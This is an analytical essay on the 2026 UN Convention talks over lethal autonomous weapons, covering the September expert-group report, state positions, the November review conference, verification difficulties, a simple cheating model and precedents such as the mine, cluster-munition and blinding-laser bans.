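The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A government can even block a protocol that it would never have to join. It may have reason to, because even in countries that don't join, a treaty can affect what companies will sell, what allies will do in a joint operation and how the public sees a weapon.

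The case for the rule is that it keeps the countries that build these weapons in the talks. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if those countries stayed out, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). That is true of the weapons those countries keep for themselves, but less so of weapons they want to sell, because their customers might join the treaty.

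### The September report

In 2023 the parties asked the Convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, for the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the main elements are these:

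- The report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. It leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing.
- States should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, with suitable limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation.
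- People should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.
- States should guard against biased data, biased models and automation bias.
- Responsibility for using the weapon can't pass to a machine.

An officer who follows the Pentagon's directive would object to little here. The July draft had gone further by prohibiting the use of these weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also required their targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC still wanted to add a ban on targeting people and restore a rule from earlier drafts that let the weapons target only objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it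 stood or strengthen it.

States weakened the text at the preparatory meeting. Brazil complained there that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that it no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba added that ethical considerations had been removed too. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats pushed for many of these deletions on the last day. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified. The meeting was closed, and each of the two countries had about ten lawyers there, so smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

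Several of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The US government can waive or rewrite that directive, and the Pentagon was already revising it. The deletions therefore suggest that Washington objected partly to accepting these duties internationally, whatever it thought of them as military practice.

The wording on human judgement also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the draft to what several delegations described as "control and human judgment" in the final text. In 2025 the United States had argued that the combined phrase was a new term that states would interpret differently, and that the law of war didn't require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The new order may be deliberate, because it makes it less clear that the control has to be human. Italy understood the text to allow people to exercise judgement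 and control indirectly as well as directly. On that reading, as under the American directive, nobody would have to approve each target.

Governments disagree on whether the report still contains prohibitions. France and Spain said it kept the division between weapons to ban and weapons to regulate, while Cuba said the division was gone. In the ICRC's view, the group only confirmed general principles of existing law.

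### What governments wanted next

The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that states could put such a document into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Speed is an advantage, but a government can also abandon a voluntary rule quickly.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China supported developing rules within the Convention, but only through a mandate everyone could accept, and it didn't call for a treaty. Britain asked for a new mandate with "broad support" and also avoided saying whether the rules should be legally binding.

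France and Germany were closer to the treaty's supporters. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but offered to accept something less. Germany wanted work towards "a meaningful instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, and quickly. The table compares the proposals with what the parties eventually adopted:

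| | Kind of instrument | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes better show how many governments want to move faster. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's parties to proceed to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

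That is 97% of the votes cast, since abstentions don't count as votes, but the resolution isn't binding. At least 35 of the 163 states also have no say in the Convention's decisions, because it has only 128 parties. And a state can favour negotiations without wanting a binding result. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes even those 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

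### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegations weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts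 of his account rest on what delegates told him in the corridors. But the adopted text doesn't contain the word "negotiate", which is consistent with his account.

The expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument. It will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs developing. It must then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Its first session begins on 1 March 2027, and it reports to the parties in 2028. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in the group and can block the protocol itself when the parties meet.

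Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The change seems to be a small step forward, because the group previously only had to list elements and now has to write the document.

Supporters of a treaty could also leave the Convention and write one with any willing states, as Løvold expects. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks.

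### Could anyone check?

If a treaty banned drones that choose people as targets, an inspector at an air base might not be able to identify them. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can have the same camera, processor, radio and explosive as one that doesn't. The only difference may be a software setting, which the army could change after the inspection. Nuclear arms treaties have been easier to check because they mostly limited missiles, silos and bombers, which take years to build and which satellites can count.

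Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few armies would agree, because the code would help an enemy work out how to fool the weapon. Even with the code, inspectors might miss hidden instructions, since Englert and colleagues proved that no tool can find every one in every possible program.

The expert group has faced a similar problem even without inspectors. France and the United States both told the preparatory meeting that the group still had to work out how states should review a weapon after modifying it. If governments can't agree on when an update turns their own drone into a new weapon, they will find it even harder to decide this about another country's drone.

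Records of attacks could help show whether states are keeping to agreed limits. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, suggested in 2013 that armies keep a log of each attack, with the sensor images and the name of the person who approved it. The army would keep the log secret but give an international body its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one letter of the log would change the hash. If somebody later alleged a violation, the army could produce the log, and the body could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would stop an army from inventing an excuse after an investigation had begun, but not from recording a false approval at the time of the attack or refusing to hand over the log.

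Wreckage can also provide evidence. The chair understood the September report's definition to depend on what a system can do, so investigators who recovered a drone like the one from Zaporizhzhia would not have to prove that it chose its own target that day. But many drones with recognition software could attack by themselves after a small change. Banning them all would also ban weapons that armies use under close control, while exempting them would make the treaty easy to evade.

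Limits on where armies use autonomous weapons, and against which targets, are probably easier to check than limits on software. If a treaty banned the weapons in towns, a crater in a town would at least be a reason to investigate. Nobody checks compliance with many of the existing laws of war in advance either, so poor verification doesn't make a treaty pointless. But governments will accept less risk of cheating if they think it could decide a war.

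### The fear of falling behind

People use the prospect of an arms race to argue both for and against a treaty. Supporters say that without limits, each country will build autonomous weapons because its rivals might. Opponents say that honest countries will obey a treaty while others keep building the weapons. A simple model shows where the two sides differ.

Suppose two rivals each gain 3 points in a year when both hold back and 1 point when both build the weapons. If one secretly builds them while the other holds back, the cheat gains 5 and the other nothing. Over ten years, a country that keeps to the treaty while its rival does the same gains 30 points. A country that cheats for *T* years before its rival finds out and starts building gains

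5*T* + (10 − *T*) = 10 + 4*T*

That is more than 30 only if *T* is above 5. Under these invented numbers, the treaty holds if each side expects to discover cheating within five years. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but the larger the advantage from cheating, the faster it has to work. If a secret force could win a war in its first year, even quick detection would come too late.

The model also assumes that each country would rather have neither side build autonomous weapons than have both build them. Russia and the United States say that these weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and a country short of soldiers may want them whatever its enemy does. If two rivals were both better off when both built the weapons, neither would have a reason to sign an agreement, and better inspections wouldn't change that.

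An army with millions of supervised drones could remove human supervision with a software update, perhaps within days. This makes it less risky to sign a treaty requiring supervision, since a country that caught a rival cheating could quickly do the same. But in a crisis, each side would expect the other to send the update first, so the treaty might hold in peacetime but fail in the kind of war it was meant to regulate.

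### Mines, cluster bombs and lasers

Campaigners often point to three earlier agreements as evidence that states can ban a weapon.

A treaty can change what armies do even without the great powers, including some armies outside it. In 1996 the Convention's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to write their own treaty, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 have since joined and have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet for many years the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines.

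This precedent has become weaker. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine ban treaty because they thought they might need mines against an invasion. Giving up mines was also a modest loss for most armies, while autonomy may matter much more in a future war. Autonomy is also much harder to recognise than a mine.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode until a civilian picks them up. More than 100 states adopted a ban in 2008, again outside the Convention. The ban is a discouraging precedent for keeping weapons out of a major war. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left this treaty too, in 2025.

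The treaty is more useful as a model of how to write a definition. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy itself and to deactivate itself. The negotiators allowed these sensor-equipped weapons because they expected them to leave fewer unexploded bombs among civilians. States could draw similarly precise lines for autonomous weapons, although inspectors couldn't check a program as simply as they can weigh a bomb.

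The ban on blinding lasers is the closest procedural precedent, since states adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the same Convention, by consensus and before any army had used the weapons widely. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have made such lasers a regular part of its arsenal. States can therefore agree on a ban under the consensus rule when the major powers are willing.

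States were willing to accept the protocol on blinding lasers partly because they gave up little. It bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. A ban on drones that hunt individual people might be narrow enough for states to accept too. A ban on autonomy in general would require them to give up far more, because the same software also steers, navigates and finds tanks.

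### What two tiers could hold

Many of the treaty's supporters want it to have two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. This approach could partly satisfy all three positions.

Supporters of prohibition would get the bans they want on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, if negotiators kept those bans. Someone who agrees with Asaro that a person must judge every use of lethal force would still object to the second tier, because it would let a swarm choose which tanks to attack.

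Supporters of existing law could accept most of the second tier, since the Pentagon already requires testing, legal review and limits on time and area. They could probably also accept a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit, if it only restated the law. The September deletions suggest even this would be difficult. The main obstacle is a ban on targeting people. The American directive permits weapons that target people once they pass a senior review, and a government that expects these weapons to spare civilians has little reason to give them up.

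The TNO scheme would fit easily in the second tier. If the commander approved a plan that fixed each target and the time of attack, the September report's definition would not cover the attack. If the plan let drones hunt scattered tanks, the treaty's limits on area, duration and type of target could serve as hard constraints, and the scheme would use its goal function to choose among the plans that met them. A treaty could accept the scheme as one way of exercising control without requiring every country to adopt it.

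### Comparing goal functions

If several countries adopted goal functions, each might want to know how the others valued civilian lives. No state appears to have proposed this in Geneva.

Publishing the weights would not be enough, because the number of civilian deaths a system would accept depends on the ratio between the most points a commander may give a target and the points subtracted for each death. Suppose Country A subtracts 10 points for each civilian death and lets a commander give at most 10 points for destroying a rocket launcher. Country B subtracts 50 points but allows up to 100. For a strike that is certain to succeed, A's system would accept up to 10/10 = 1 expected civilian death and B's up to 100/50 = 2, even though B subtracts five times as many points per death.

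A better method would be to give both systems the same few hundred imaginary attacks and compare their choices. Neither country would have to reveal its code or weights, though an opponent who saw enough answers could estimate them. Allies might accept this, because they fight together and need to know whether a partner's system would strike when theirs would not. The United States has suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, and shared test cases could be part of that.

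Rivals would have much less reason to believe the results. A country could submit a cautious function for the test and use a different one in war. It could also keep the tested function but change the software that predicts civilian deaths. With a weight of 10 on civilian deaths, a system that predicts half the true risk behaves like an accurate system with a weight of 5, and inspecting the published function would not reveal the difference.
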